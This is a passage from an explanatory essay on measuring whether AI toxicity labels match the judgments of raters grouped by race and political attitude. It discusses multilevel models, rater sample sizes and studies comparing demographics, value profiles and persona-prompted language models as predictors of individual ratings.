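$G_j$ is 1 for members of group A, and $L_j$ is 1 for liberals. The terms $u_j$ and $v_i$ give each rater and each text its own baseline. In log-odds, the racial gap is $\beta_1$ among conservatives and $\beta_1+\beta_3$ among liberals. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) uses a related model to test whether people across the political spectrum rate AI-written notes on X more favourably than human-written ones. That model treats politics as a continuous scale and lets the AI notes' advantage vary along it.

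When there are many small cells, a multilevel model can also pull each cell's estimate toward what the other cells predict. Suppose that raters' match rates vary by 10 points within a cell, and that the cells' true averages differ from the prediction by about 3 points. The estimate for a cell with 50 raters then gives about 82% of the weight to that cell's own result, compared with 39% for a cell with seven raters. This makes the estimates steadier, but if those seven people differ from everyone else, the model will shrink most of the difference away.

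None of these methods can adjust for unmeasured attitudes. A correlation of 0.70 means politics accounts for only about half of the variation in racist beliefs, so two groups with the same share of liberals could still differ in those beliefs.

### How few raters remain

If race and politics were unrelated in the second study, its 173 raters would include about 10 Black conservatives, who gave about 18 ratings each. If people's match rates vary by 10 points, the 95% margin for comparing them with the White conservatives would be about 10 points either way, wider than the gap in the example. The first study probably had about 24 Black conservatives, but each rated only 15 posts.

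The Measuring Hate Speech dataset is more promising. Giorgi and colleagues count 7,910 raters with a recorded ideology. If 8% of these raters are Black and a quarter of the Black raters are conservative, the dataset would include about 160 Black conservatives. But the recorded ideology is a single self-description from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative", which can't replace the seven attitude scales.

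### How well demographics predict one person's ratings

Some researchers doubt that demographic groups are the right unit. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested how much group membership helps a model predict individual toxicity ratings.

The experiment used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people. The baseline model had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that person's labels. A second version added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same extra layers, but with people shuffled between the groups at random.

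The real groups didn't help. For women's ratings, macro F1 was 62.2% without group layers, 62.3% with the real groups and 62.4% with shuffled ones. For men's, the scores were 68.0%, 67.7% and 67.6%. None of the differences between versions was significant for any group. (The six-point difference between men and women isn't an alignment gap, because they rated different comments.)

This was a demanding test, because the baseline had already learned from about 17 of each person's own ratings. Group membership added nothing noticeable to those ratings, but this doesn't show how useful it is when we know nothing else about a person. The test also didn't include race among the traits.

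In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people from five datasets, including the POPQUORN comments and DICES. The input was the text alone or the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the rater's ID number, or both.

When the same raters appeared in training and testing, demographic details improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. With new raters, neither helped more than negligibly. The researchers then separated raters with a unique combination of traits from those with a common one. Nearly all of the improvement from demographics was for the first group, whose traits work like an ID number. The model had learned to recognise particular people, but little about how race or age relates to ratings.

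However, macro F1 depends only on the model's top answer. Black raters on POPQUORN gave somewhat higher scores than White raters, and a model could learn that difference without changing its top answer on most comments. The model would also have few Black raters to learn from.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used a more sensitive measure. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the rater's actual answer, so even a small shift in probability counts. The usable information in a description of a rater is the average drop in log loss on new raters when the model sees that description:

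$$\text{information}=\text{loss}_{\text{text only}}-\text{loss}_{\text{text and description}}.$$

"Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation" compared three kinds of information for predicting a person's ratings on six datasets: demographics, examples of the person's other ratings, and a "value profile", a short text about the person's values that a language model wrote from those examples. Demographics generally gave a small and insignificant gain, except on OpinionQA, where the traits included political affiliation and the questions were often political. On the four largest datasets, value profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the examples.

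Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into clusters by value profile. On DICES, two clusters kept 60% of the usable information, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. The clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. That comparison favors the clusters, though, because a rater's own ratings determine the cluster, while demographics are known before the person rates anything. Some clusters may also reflect strictness rather than values, separating people who call most things unsafe from people who rarely do.

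### Why group averages still matter

A model can serve one group worse on average even if a rater's group says little about whether the model will match any single rating, just as it could despite the low pseudo-R² in the pooled regression. In the invented example, the best guess about any single rating is that the model will match it, whatever the rater's race. But the model contradicts 32% of group B's ratings and 26% of group A's, so group B's members disagree with its labels nearly a quarter more often. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) makes the related claim that gaps in which people do the rating lead to unequal protection from toxicity.

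Group B's members still disagree with the model more often, even though politics explains the gap. But the explanation changes the remedy, because adding more conservatives of either race might fix the problem, while adding more group B raters with the same politics as group A's would not.

Attitudes can also come from a group's experience. A Black rater may say discrimination is still a problem because they have faced it, and may rate anti-Black posts as more offensive for the same reason. Controlling for racist beliefs would then remove part of the effect of race, just as adjusting for sensitivity can. The near-zero partial correlation for race in the first study therefore isn't evidence that race is irrelevant.

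How far this applies depends on the trait and the attitude. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found no significant relationship between raters' gender or age and their moral foundations, which are scores for how much they care about each of five moral concerns. Adjusting for those scores would therefore probably change a gender or age gap very little.

### Newer models and political groups

Direct comparisons between a model's labels and those of raters grouped by measured beliefs still seem rare. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) comes fairly close, comparing model labels for comments on LGBTQ+ news with labels from raters of different political parties. Model scores were similar against Democrats' and Independents' labels but lower against Republicans'. The gap could reflect a political lean, or Republican raters may have agreed less with each other, which would lower any model's score.

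*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) starts from earlier findings that language models lean left-liberal, and argues that an AI labeler with a fixed lean will underrepresent some annotators. That is plausible, but we can't infer how a model rates a slur or a swearword from a left-liberal answer to a political questionnaire, so the lean in its labels needs to be measured separately.

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested models that were given political personas. With Llama 3.1 8B, two personas agreed on about 92% of labels, whether they came from the same corner of the political spectrum or from different ones. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, agreement ranged from 95.5% within one corner to 90.4% between opposite corners. These figures describe models playing assigned roles. Giorgi and colleagues found that the biases of such personas differ markedly from those of human raters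 with the same traits, so personas can't substitute for the missing Black conservatives.

A direct test could have a current model rate the 571 posts that Sap and colleagues used, under default prompting. A multilevel regression would then compare its ratings with each person's, using race, politics and the belief scores without splitting those scores at the average. Each kind of post would need a separate result, since conservatives are stricter on some and more lenient on others. The groups that combine race and politics would still be too small, but anyone collecting a larger dataset could include the same one-item attitude scales by adding seven questions per rater.
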